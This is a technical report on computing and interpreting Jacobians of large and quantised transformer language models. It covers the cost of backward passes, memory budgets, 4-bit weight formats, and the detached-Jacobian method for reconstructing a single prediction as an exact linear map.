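# Computing Full Jacobians of Very Large and Quantised Language Models

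## Jacobians, backward passes and weight quantisation

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and outputs is the matrix of its first derivatives. Each row corresponds to an output and each column to an input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. A large language model is such a function, taking numbers that represent a text and returning a score for every possible next word. Its Jacobian at a given text describes how those scores respond to small changes in the input numbers, and can be analysed with ordinary linear algebra. This is useful because nobody can read the model's behaviour directly from its billions of weights.

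Computing the Jacobian of a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters raises three questions. The first is how much time and memory the computation takes. The second is how much quantisation changes the Jacobian, since models of this size are often distributed with their weights rounded to about four bits each. The third is how much a researcher can learn from the Jacobian without retraining the model.

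### The path of a token

The models in this report are decoders, a type of transformer network that reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One example is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a family of openly released models from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 80 layers, a model width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

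The embedding is a table with one row of 8,192 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When a token comes in, its row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, and its length is the model width, d. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of the architecture around it. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block:

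$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(\text{norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

The normalisation step keeps the numbers in a workable range. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant.

Attention is the only place where token positions exchange information. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each of those vectors by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the current position.

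The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In Llama 3 it is gated:

$$\text{FeedForward}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,]$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Two matrices each expand the 8,192 numbers to 28,672, one expanded vector scales the other, and a third matrix brings the product back to 8,192. Across 80 layers, these three matrices hold about 56 billion of the 70 billion weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks and a router sends each token through only a few of them, so each token uses only part of the weights.

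After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one score per vocabulary entry. A final softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Most of this computation is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. But the attention weights, gates and normalising factors depend on the text, so the Jacobian has to be computed separately for each text. If they were constant, everything up to the scores would be a single linear map, the same for every text.

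### A Jacobian small enough to check by hand

Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = 3x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_1 x_2$$

At the input (5, 4) the output is (15, 20). The derivative of y₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 4 here, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 5. So the Jacobian at this input is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second output acts as a simple gate, with one input scaling the other, so the second row of the Jacobian depends on the input. At (1, 1) that row would be (1, 1). If both inputs rise by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts that the outputs rise by 0.3 and 0.9. They actually rise by 0.3 and 0.91, and the extra 0.01 comes from curvature, which a first derivative leaves out.

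A Jacobian predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly, so multiplying it by the input does not generally reproduce the output. For example, multiplying J by the input (5, 4) gives (15, 40), while the function gives (15, 20). *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead uses the detached Jacobian, which holds attention weights, gates and normalisation factors at their computed values and so reproduces the output at that one input. To distinguish the two, the true derivative matrix, with nothing held fixed, is called the conventional Jacobian.

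In a language model, the input might be the residual stream at one position in an early layer, and the output the residual stream at the last position in the final layer. Both are vectors of length d, so the full Jacobian is a d-by-d matrix, with about 67 million entries when d is 8,192. Since attention carries information forward from every earlier position, a text of twenty tokens has twenty such matrices for its last position alone. Averaging over positions and many prompts gives a single matrix per layer, as in the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

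These are derivatives with respect to activations, the vectors that flow through the model. Training instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here.

### One row or one column at a time

Software computes a large Jacobian using forward and backward passes instead of writing down formulas for its entries. A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse order and applies the chain rule at each one.

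In the small example, a backward pass can compute how each input affects the second output. It starts with the vector (0, 1) on the outputs, which selects y₂. The local derivatives of the multiplication x₁x₂ are 4 and 5, so the pass returns (4, 5), the second row of J. Starting with (1, 0) gives the first row, (3, 0), and starting with (1, 1) gives (7, 5), the sum of the two rows. In general, a backward pass computes a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, called the vector-Jacobian product, without forming the matrix.

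Unlike reverse mode, forward mode starts from the inputs. It takes a direction in which they change and computes the resulting rates of change as it evaluates the function. For example, the direction (1, 0) means that x₁ changes and x₂ does not. The first output then changes at rate 3 and the second at rate 4, which gives (3, 4), the first column of the Jacobian. In general, a forward pass gives a weighted sum of the columns, called the Jacobian-vector product.

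The same thing happens at scale. For a network of 80 layers the chain rule writes the Jacobian as a product with one factor per layer:

$$J = J_{80} \cdots J_2\, J_1$$

Because a layer only adds to the residual stream, each factor is the identity matrix plus the derivative of whatever the layer added. A backward pass puts a row vector on the left of this product and multiplies towards the input. A forward-mode pass puts a column vector on the right and multiplies towards the output. Neither pass builds any of the factors, which keeps the computation for a single pass low. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for this kind of computation, either product takes about three times the arithmetic of evaluating the function once. A backward pass uses more memory, and its memory use grows with the depth of the network, because it has to keep intermediate values that forward mode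 can discard as it goes.

Computing the whole matrix takes one backward pass per row, each with a different starting vector. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give the total as d backward passes, which is 8,192 for the Llama model above. The matrix is square, so building it by columns with forward-mode passes takes just as many. The choice between the two modes depends more on token positions. One backward pass from the last position yields a row of the Jacobian for every earlier position, whereas one forward-mode pass from an early position yields a column for every later one. The backward pass is therefore the natural tool for explaining a single prediction.

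### Directions, gains and stable rank

Once the matrix exists, somebody has to make sense of 67 million numbers. The usual instrument is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a list. Each item on the list has an input direction, an output direction and a gain (the singular value), and the gains run from largest to smallest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For the small matrix J the list has two items:

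| Input direction | Output direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) | 6.71 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (0.95, −0.32) | 2.24 |

So when both inputs rise together, the function amplifies the change almost sevenfold, and most of it appears in the second output. When one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the response is a third as strong and appears mainly in the first output. In a language model, each direction is a vector whose length equals the model's width, and Golden interprets these vectors as words by finding the closest tokens in the vocabulary.

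How many items on the list matter? The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every gain that is not exactly zero, which is of little use with real numbers from a real computer. The stable rank weighs them instead:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where σ₁ is the largest gain. For J it is (45 + 5) / 45, or about 1.1, so one direction dominates. As *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) sets out, the stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and changes continuously with the matrix. That second property is welcome in work on rounded models, because a trace of rounding noise can push the ordinary rank up to its maximum while the stable rank hardly moves.

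A low stable rank is still easy to over-interpret. An 8,192-by-8,192 matrix with one gain of 100 and 8,191 gains of 1 has a stable rank of about 1.8, even though it doesn't shrink inputs in any direction. The low value means that the largest gain is much larger than the rest. Showing that the rest have no effect would take a separate argument.

### Rounding the weights

At 16 bits per weight, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks this by storing each weight as a short code and keeping one scale, a shared multiplier, for a whole group of weights. Take the four weights

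0.42, −0.11, 0.03, −0.70

and suppose the codes are the whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit into four bits. The largest weight should land on the largest code, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing by the scale and rounding gives the codes 4, −1, 0 and −7. To use the weights, the software multiplies the codes by the scale again and gets

0.4, −0.1, 0.0, −0.7

No error exceeds 0.03, but one small weight has been rounded to zero. Outliers make this problem much worse. If the last weight were −2.8, the scale would have to be 0.4, the codes would be 1, 0, 0 and −7, and the second weight would also be rounded to zero. This is why practical formats give each small block of weights its own scale.

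INT4, the integer format, works as in the example, with evenly spaced levels and one scale per block. NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) places its sixteen levels closer together near zero, because a trained network's weights tend to follow a bell curve.

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the fifteen values that its codes can represent: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, bringing storage to about 4.5 bits per weight, and the whole weight matrix shares a further scale. According to figures in NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, the format reduces storage roughly 3.5-fold compared with 16-bit weights, so the 140 gigabytes become about 40.

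How a model computes with a quantisation format matters more for its derivatives than the format itself, and cannot be determined from the format's name. Under weight-only quantisation, the software converts the stored codes back before each multiplication, and the activations stay in 16 bits or more. The result is an ordinary smooth network with slightly altered weights, and it has an ordinary Jacobian. Other schemes round the activations too. W4A4, for example, means four-bit weights and four-bit activations. Huang and colleagues explain that rounding both is appealing because it speeds up the arithmetic, not just the storage. But a rounded activation is a step function of its input, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Any useful Jacobian of such a model therefore depends on a convention for what to use in place of that derivative.

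Even when only the weights are quantised, rounding changes the Jacobian both directly, through the weights, and indirectly, through the activations. In the earlier function y₁ = 3x₁, y₂ = x₁x₂, rounding the weight 3 to 2.9 changes the top-left entry of J to 2.9. If the weight stays at 3 but rounding in an earlier layer moves x₁ from 5 to 4.9, the bottom-right entry changes from 5 to 4.9. In a deep network, the indirect effect acts through every later gate, attention weight and normalising factor.

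The total effect of quantisation on an analysis is its quantisation shift, the difference between the result for the quantised model and the result for the original. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to this shift because benchmarks measure only final answers, and two models can give the same answers while their derivatives differ. For example, Huang and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stays within about one percent of its 8-bit version after conversion to NVFP4, scoring 84 instead of 85 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Their comparison also starts from 8 bits, not 16.

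## Estimating time and memory before starting

A few multiplications are enough to estimate the time and memory a Jacobian will take, and they are worth doing before renting hardware. The inputs are the model's width, its number of parameters, the length of the prompt and the choice of which derivatives to compute. That choice matters most. Depending on it, the result for the same model and prompt can take up anywhere from 268 megabytes to a few petabytes.

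### Five Jacobians of the same model

The table below is for Llama 3.3 70B, which has a width d of 8,192 and a vocabulary V of 128,256 entries, the same dimensions as the earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The prompt has T = 1,000 tokens, P is the number of parameters, and each matrix entry is a four-byte float32. All figures are calculated from these dimensions, not measured. "Logits" are the model's scores for the vocabulary entries before the final softmax.

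| Outputs | Inputs | Entries | Size | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last output vector | One input token | d² | 268 MB | 8,192 |
| Last output vector | All 1,000 input tokens | T × d² | 268 GB | 8,192 |
| Every output vector | Every token up to that position | T(T + 1)/2 × d² | 134 TB | 8.2 million |
| Logits at the last position | One input token | V × d | 4.2 GB | 8,192, if factored |
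| Last output vector | All weights | P × d | 2.3 PB | 8,192 |

One backward pass from the last position covers all the earlier ones, so the first two rows of the table need the same number of passes, and the matrices for the other 999 tokens add only to the storage needed. Short prompts need little storage. The eight-token prompt that Golden uses as a running example would take 2.1 GB. For long prompts, it often helps to reduce the data after each pass. Each pass returns one matrix row for each of the 1,000 tokens, 33 MB in all, and a program that needs only the average over tokens can average these rows and then discard them.

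The third row takes much more compute because each output position needs its own 8,192 passes. Few analyses need every pair of positions separately, though. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts each backward pass with a one at every output position. The pass then returns derivatives of the sum over output positions, so 8,192 passes are enough again. You can't separate the terms of that sum afterwards, so this only suits an analysis that would average over positions anyway.

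The logit Jacobian looks as if it should take 128,256 passes, one per vocabulary entry. But the logits z are the unembedding matrix W times the final normalised vector y, as Liu and colleagues write it, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = W\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

W is already part of the model, so only the 268 MB matrix on the right needs to be stored. It can be multiplied by W when needed, or by a single row of W if only one word matters. If the stored matrix ends at the residual stream before the final normalisation, the product must also include the derivative of that normalisation, between W and the stored matrix. This takes almost no extra time or memory, since for RMSNorm the derivative is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank one.

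The last row describes a different matrix, with a column for every weight. curvlinops, a Python library for working with very large matrices of derivatives, defines it with one row for each output of each example, and only multiplies it by vectors, without forming it. People who object that the full Jacobian of a large model could never fit on a disk are probably thinking of this matrix, and their objection doesn't apply to the d-by-d matrix.

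### The arithmetic of a backward pass

We can estimate the running time by counting the operations at a single weight matrix. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx for one token. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight. The backward pass converts g, a row vector of derivatives with respect to y, into derivatives with respect to x by computing gW, which takes another 2 FLOPs per weight.

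Training also requires the derivatives with respect to W itself, which take a further 2 FLOPs per weight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide from the JAX project, therefore gives 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the same figures to estimate the compute needed for training runs. A Jacobian with respect to activations doesn't need the weight derivatives, so the backward pass takes about as many FLOPs as the forward pass. However, a program that leaves gradients switched on for the weights may do twice the arithmetic in the backward pass, and may also set aside memory for gradients as large as the model.

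Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing for AI, puts the ratio of backward to forward arithmetic in ordinary training at 2:1 in most layers but 1:1 in the first. Nothing precedes the first layer, so training computes derivatives only with respect to its weights. The Jacobian computation needs only the derivatives with respect to each layer's input, so its ratio is 1:1 in every layer. JAX's general figure of three times the computation needed to evaluate the function is higher because it includes the evaluation itself and allows for products in which both factors vary.

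With one backward pass per row, the total is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times P \times T \times d$$

For 70 billion parameters and 128 tokens, this comes to 2 × 70 billion × 128 × 8,192, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At an assumed speed of 400 TFLOP/s, the computation takes 367 seconds, or about six minutes. The single forward pass before it adds 0.05 seconds. At the same speed, the 1,000-token prompt in the table takes 48 minutes for the last output vector and about 17 days for all pairs of positions.

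In a mixture-of-experts model, P counts only the parameters that a given token uses, though the memory still has to hold all of them.

For the 70B model, the rule overestimates by about 3 percent, because it includes the embedding and unembedding tables, which a backward pass from the final residual stream to the input vectors doesn't use. The size of the error follows from the model's published dimensions. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists 64 attention heads of size 128, and *LIMINAL* (2025), which models the speed limits of text generation, adds that these heads share 8 sets of keys and values (the projected vectors that attention compares and mixes). The published dimensions give about 151 million attention weights and 705 million feed-forward weights per layer, or 68.5 billion over 80 layers. The two tables hold the remaining 2.1 billion.

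The estimate also leaves out attention's comparisons between positions, which multiply activations by activations rather than by weights. In the backward pass, these add roughly 8 × layers × T × d FLOPs per token, an increase of half a percent at 128 tokens and 4 percent at 1,000. They would equal the rest of the arithmetic only at around 27,000 tokens, or at a greater length if the software skips comparisons with future positions. For the prompts normally analysed this way, neither correction is significant compared with the uncertainty about speed.

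Analysing the finished matrix takes much less computation than computing it. A singular value decomposition takes on the order of 20d³ operations, about 10¹³ here. That is less arithmetic than a single backward pass over 128 tokens, although GPUs run the decomposition less efficiently.

### Why measured runs are slower

Six minutes is closer to a minimum than a forecast. EleutherAI's formula for running time divides the number of operations by the throughput the hardware actually achieves, which can be far below the advertised peak. The 400 TFLOP/s figure above assumes large, well-organised matrix multiplications, which computing a Jacobian one row at a time does not produce.

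The FLOP rule underestimates the time for short prompts mainly because the GPU has to read the weights from its memory in every pass. At an assumed 3.3 TB per second, reading 140 GB of 16-bit weights takes 42 milliseconds, however short the prompt is. The arithmetic takes 45 milliseconds for 128 tokens but less than 3 milliseconds for eight, so with an eight-token prompt the GPU spends most of its time reading weights. By the FLOP rule, the full Jacobian for eight tokens should take 23 seconds, but computing it one row at a time takes nearly six minutes. Spreading the model over several GPUs speeds up the reading and the arithmetic together, so the imbalance remains.

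Row batching runs one backward pass with many different starting vectors, say 64, so the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. This brings the speed closer to the figure that the rule assumes, but it does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues timed attributions for one French sentence, running the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, whose width is 2,048, on a CPU. A forward pass took 0.9 seconds and an attribution that needs one backward pass took 1.4 seconds, so the backward pass took about half a second. At that rate, 2,048 separate backward passes would take 17 minutes. Their attribution based on the full Jacobian took only 153 seconds, presumably because the passes in a batch share most of their overhead. It was still about a hundred times slower than the one-direction version, which is a reason to use methods that compute only a few directions.

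Several things still slow the computation after batching. Normalisation and softmax move a lot of data for the little arithmetic they do. GPUs that share a model have to exchange vectors in every layer, and converting quantised weights takes time. The code may also be unoptimised. According to its documentation, *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference implementation of the Jacobian lens, is unoptimised and spends most of its fitting time on the backward pass. The largest-scale run so far, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, used a model of about 950 billion parameters. It computed 64 rows per pass and took about 526 seconds per 128-token prompt on eight H200 GPUs.

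The best time estimate therefore comes from a trial. With 64 rows per batch, the Llama model needs 128 batches per prompt. Timing two or three batches after a warm-up and multiplying the average by 128 gives a time per prompt that includes all of these effects without modelling them.

### One pass, every layer

An analysis often compares many layers, but they don't need separate budgets, because one backward pass from the output gives a Jacobian row for every layer it reaches. After the pass has gone through layers 80 to 41, its vector is a row of the Jacobian from the residual stream after layer 40 to the output. After one more layer, it is a row of the Jacobian from the residual stream after layer 39. The program only has to copy the vector at each of these points, and the pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this for every layer.

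The amount of arithmetic depends on the earliest layer whose Jacobian is needed. Going back to layer 40 of 80 takes about half the arithmetic of going back to the input. In either case, the same passes also give the Jacobians for the later layers, because they all share the same output. If the output moves to a different layer, the passes have to start again from there.

The storage does grow. Eighty matrices averaged over token positions take up 21 GB, but keeping them separate for each position of a 128-token prompt would take 2.7 TB.

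### What has to fit in memory

The weights take the most memory, at 140 GB in 16 bits. The saved activations take the next most. These are the intermediate values that the backward pass uses to compute local derivatives. Normalisation, attention and the gated feed-forward block require them because their derivatives depend on the input, but multiplication by a fixed matrix does not, because its derivative is the matrix itself.

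For the Llama model, this means the vectors entering the two normalisation steps, the queries, keys and values, the attention output, and three vectors of length 28,672 in the feed-forward block. Together they contain about 121,000 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, the 80 layers take 19 MB per token, or 2.5 GB for 128 tokens and 19 GB for 1,000. The exact amount depends on the software. An implementation that also stores the attention weights needs another 10 GB at 1,000 tokens, which grows with the square of the prompt length.

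Row batching uses additional memory, and the amount depends on the implementation. A simple method runs 64 copies of the prompt through the model and starts the backward pass from a different row in each copy. This works with almost any model code, but it also stores 64 copies of the activations, which increases their memory use from 2.5 GB to 158 GB. The alternative is to run the forward pass once and vectorise only the backward pass. curvlinops does this for its own Jacobians with PyTorch's vmap function, sharing the weights and input across the batch and varying only the starting vectors. Only the intermediate derivatives then grow with the batch, taking about 15 MB per row at their widest point, or 1 GB for 64 rows. However, every operation in the model has to support vectorisation, and specialised GPU code sometimes doesn't.

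If the activations still do not fit in memory, the program can save only the residual stream between layers and recompute the rest, running each layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. This technique, called activation checkpointing, reduces the saved values for 128 tokens from 2.5 GB to 0.17 GB, plus the full set for the layer being processed.

Checkpointing adds proportionally more compute to a row-by-row Jacobian than to training. In training, it raises the compute per parameter and token from 6 FLOPs to 8, an increase of a third. For the Jacobian, it adds a forward pass to every backward pass, which raises the compute from 2 FLOPs to 4 and doubles the running time. Batching the rows can remove nearly all of this overhead if the program recomputes each layer once for the whole batch. The extra arithmetic for a batch of 64 rows is then under 2 percent. If the program instead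 runs 64 copies of the prompt, it repeats the recomputation for every copy, and the running time still doubles.

### Dividing the work between machines

The rows of a Jacobian do not depend on one another, so two machines can each compute half of them and then combine the results. Both machines have to run the forward pass, but this adds little time because computing the rows takes thousands of passes. *jspace lenses*, a collection of Jacobian lenses for five open models with up to 27 billion parameters, split all its fits this way.

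An average over many prompts can also be divided by prompt, which is what the *jacobian-lens* documentation recommends. If one machine averages over n₁ prompts and another over n₂, the combined result is

$$J = \frac{n_1 J_1 + n_2 J_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

This is the same average one machine would compute, apart from rounding. Dividing the work by prompt is simpler to organise than dividing it by rows, and each finished part can be used as a lens on its own. With a single prompt, only dividing by rows helps.

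Neither method reduces the memory that each machine needs, because every machine still holds a complete model. When the model is too large for one GPU, its weights have to be divided among several, either by giving each GPU some of the layers or by cutting every matrix into slices. It makes sense to divide the model across only as many GPUs as it needs to fit, and to use any others for additional copies working on other rows or prompts, since the copies don't need to communicate until the end.

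### Larger models and quantised weights

The total arithmetic is roughly proportional to depth times the cube of the width, because the number of parameters grows roughly with depth times the square of the width and the number of backward passes grows with the width. The next table applies the same calculation to the three model sizes whose dimensions *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists, assuming one 128-token prompt and 400 TFLOP/s for each.

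| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Time for all rows | 21 seconds | 6 minutes | 71 minutes |
| One d-by-d matrix | 67 MB | 268 MB | 1.1 GB |
| One matrix per layer | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 135 GB |
| Saved activations | 0.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 7.3 GB |
| Weights in 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| Weights in 4.5 bits | 4.5 GB | 39 GB | 228 GB |

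Going from a 70B to a 405B model increases the parameters 5.8-fold and doubles the width, so the time increases almost twelvefold. Doubling the number of tokens in the prompt only doubles the arithmetic and the saved activations, and the matrix for one pair of positions stays the same size.

Weight-only quantisation reduces the size of the weights and the time spent reading them, but not the FLOP count or the size of the activations and finished matrices. Converting the weights back to 16 bits also adds some work to every pass. But quantisation lets the 70B model's weights fit on a single 80 GB GPU, where they take up 39 GB and leave about 40 GB for activations and row batches. At 16 bits, they need at least two such GPUs, which have to communicate in every pass. The memory saving depends on the software converting the weights a little at a time. If it keeps the 16-bit versions of all the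 layers for the backward pass, the weights take up 140 GB again.

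## Computing the exact linear map of one prediction

For a single prompt, a set of matrices can replace the entire model and give exactly the same output. Golden (2025) explains in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* how to compute them with ordinary automatic differentiation and no training. Together they make up the detached Jacobian, which has one d-by-d matrix for each input token.

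The idea comes from image denoising. In 2019 Mohan and colleagues studied networks made only of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and matrix multiplications without added constants. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. More generally, f(cx) = c f(x) for any positive number c, and differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

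$$J(x)\,x = f(x)$$

Multiplying the conventional Jacobian of these networks by the input therefore already reproduces the output. This is not true of a transformer. RMSNorm, for instance, returns the same vector when its input doubles, so this product is zero. For a gated feed-forward block, the product is too large, because the block multiplies two factors that both grow with the input. Golden solves this by changing which quantities the differentiation treats as variables, while leaving the forward computation unchanged.

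### Writing each operation as a matrix times its input

Golden writes every operation in the decoder as A(x) x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Holding this matrix constant at its value for the actual input, x\*, gives a linear function, A(x\*) x, that matches the original operation at x\*.

For RMSNorm, the constant is the divisor. If g is the vector of learned multipliers, then

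$$\text{norm}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\text{diag}(g)}{\text{rms}(x^*)}\; x$$

For the gated feed-forward block, the constant is the gate:

$$\text{FeedForward}(x) \;\rightarrow\; W_{\text{down}}\,\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x^*)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}\; x$$

For an attention head, the constants are the attention weights. Write a(t, s) for the weight that position t gives to position s. The head's output at position t becomes

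$$\sum_{s \le t} a^*(t,s)\; W_O W_V\; x_s$$

where W_O W_V is the fixed matrix that the head applies to every vector it collects. The queries and keys that attention compares affect the output only through these weights, so they drop out of the map once the weights are constant.

Residual additions and multiplications by fixed matrices are already linear. With a single token, a whole layer is therefore the product (I + F N₂)(I + A N₁), where N₁ and N₂ are the two normalisations, A is attention, F is the feed-forward block and I is the identity matrix. With several tokens, attention creates many routes from an early position to the last one, and the products along all these routes add up. The final result is

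$$y = \sum_{i} J_i^{+}\, x_i$$

where y is the output vector at the last position, xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is the detached matrix for that token.

### One gated unit

A unit with one input is enough to see the difference between the two kinds of derivative. Let

$$f(x) = \text{SiLU}(2x) \times 3x$$

At x = 1 the gate is SiLU(2) = 1.76, so the output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If we hold the gate at 1.76, the function becomes 1.76 × 3x, a straight line through the origin with slope 5.28. Multiplying this slope by the input gives the original output.

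The true derivative has a second term, because the gate also rises with x. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, which the inner factor of 2 turns into 2.18. The derivative is therefore 2.18 × 3 + 1.76 × 3 = 11.83, and multiplying it by the input gives more than twice the correct output. It does, however, give a much better estimate of what happens when x rises slightly:

| | Slope at x = 1 | Slope times x | Change in output from x = 1 to x = 1.1 |
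|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | 5.28 | 5.28 | 0.53 |
| Conventional | 11.83 | 11.83 | 1.18 |
| The function itself | | 5.28 | 1.25 |

### Running it on a real model

In PyTorch, the function detach() marks a value as a constant for the backward pass without changing the value itself. The procedure is then:

1. Convert the prompt to embedding vectors and make these the variables of the differentiation.
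2. Apply detach() to the divisor in every normalisation, to the activated gate in every feed-forward block and to the attention weights in every head.
3. Run the Jacobian routine from the embeddings to the output vector. This takes d backward passes and returns one matrix per token.
4. Multiply each matrix by its token's embedding, add up the results and compare the sum with the model's output.

Fast attention code often computes the attention weights and applies them in one fused step, so a program can't access the weights to detach them. Detaching the queries and keys has the same effect, because nothing else determines the weights, and it also works with fused code.

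The modified model should give the same output as the original, which is worth checking with one run before computing anything else. If the outputs agree but the sum in step 4 does not match them, the program has probably missed a nonlinear operation. Leaving even one normalisation in the ordinary gradient path makes the sum differ from the output.

Added constants, or biases, need separate treatment. If a layer computes Wx + b, no matrix multiplied by x can generally account for b at every stage of the network, and the sum in step 4 falls short of the output by whatever the biases contribute. Golden avoids the problem by choosing models whose linear layers have none. For other models, the equation needs one extra vector:

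$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i + c$$

The vector c combines all the biases after they have passed through the later layers. Subtracting the sum from y is an easy way to get c, but the equation then balances automatically and can't be used to check the code. A check requires computing c separately, for instance by multiplying all the biases by a single variable with the value 1 and taking the detached derivative with respect to it. The query and key biases can be left out of this calculation because they only affect the attention weights.

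In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's selection of feed-forward blocks (experts), the weights it gives to their outputs, and the gate inside each selected expert must also stay fixed. The resulting map does not show why the router selected those experts or how close it came to selecting others. Golden lists only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so the article does not test this extension.

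### Accuracy and speed

Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ on Qwen 3 14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using 64-bit floating point (float64). This error is the length of the difference between the linear map's result and the model's output, divided by the length of the output. The conventional Jacobian, which Golden computed as a baseline, does not come close to reproducing the output.

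The smallest achievable error depends on the number format. The relative spacing between neighbouring float64 numbers is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Golden's typical error of around 10⁻¹⁴ is some fifty times that. (The article describes its tolerance of 10⁻¹³ as fifty times the spacing, but it is about 450 times.) The spacing is about 10⁻⁷ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16, so a correct implementation should produce errors near 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16. An error of 10⁻³ in float16 is therefore expected, but it could also hide a small mistake in the code. A float64 test on a small model with the same architecture would expose such a mistake.

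Golden reports about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B, in float32 on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. This is believable, because the weights take up only about 13 GB and the computation would run at about 16 TFLOP/s. The speed follows from the rule of 2 × P × T × d, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the model's width of 3,072.

The timing for Qwen 3 14B is harder to accept. Golden gives 20 seconds for the same prompt in float64 on a GPU with 40 GB, and the workshop version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* repeats the figure. Fourteen billion float64 weights take 112 GB. They would fit if a program stored them in 16 bits, which takes 28 GB, and converted one layer at a time, but the speed would still be hard to explain. At the model's width of 5,120, the computation needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so finishing in 20 seconds would require 57 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's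 A100, a common data-centre GPU with 40 GB, reaches at most about 20 TFLOP/s in float64.

The reported accuracy can't come from 16-bit arithmetic, so some run must have used float64 throughout. Perhaps the sentence combines the precision of one run with the time or hardware of another, or perhaps each of several GPUs had 40 GB. Neither version of the article explains the discrepancy. A float64 run of this size needs at least 112 GB of memory or layer-by-layer conversion, and timing a few rows first would help estimate how long it will take.

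### The missing 70B model

The abstract of Golden's May 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, claims results for models up to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The abstract of the October 2025 journal version claims them only up to Qwen 3 14B. The article's main text doesn't mention the 70B model, and its list of additional models contains only Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The article gives no reason for the change.

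The claim is plausible, since the 4-bit model fits on one 80 GB GPU and its converted weights are still fixed matrices, as the derivation requires. But the journal version doesn't report the Jacobian's reconstruction error or number format, or explain how the backward pass handled the 4-bit weights, and a reader would need all three to cite a detached Jacobian of a 70B model. The largest model for which the journal version supports such a claim is Qwen 3 14B.

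Even a published reconstruction error for the 70B model would not show how much quantisation changed the model's output. The test compares the output reconstructed from the quantised model's linear map with the quantised model's own output, so the two can match perfectly even if both are far from the original model's output.

### Reading the singular vectors

Golden then computes the singular value decomposition of each matrix. The model's unembedding matrix can decode the output directions into words. The input directions have no equivalent decoder, so Golden looks for the tokens whose embeddings are closest in direction to each one.

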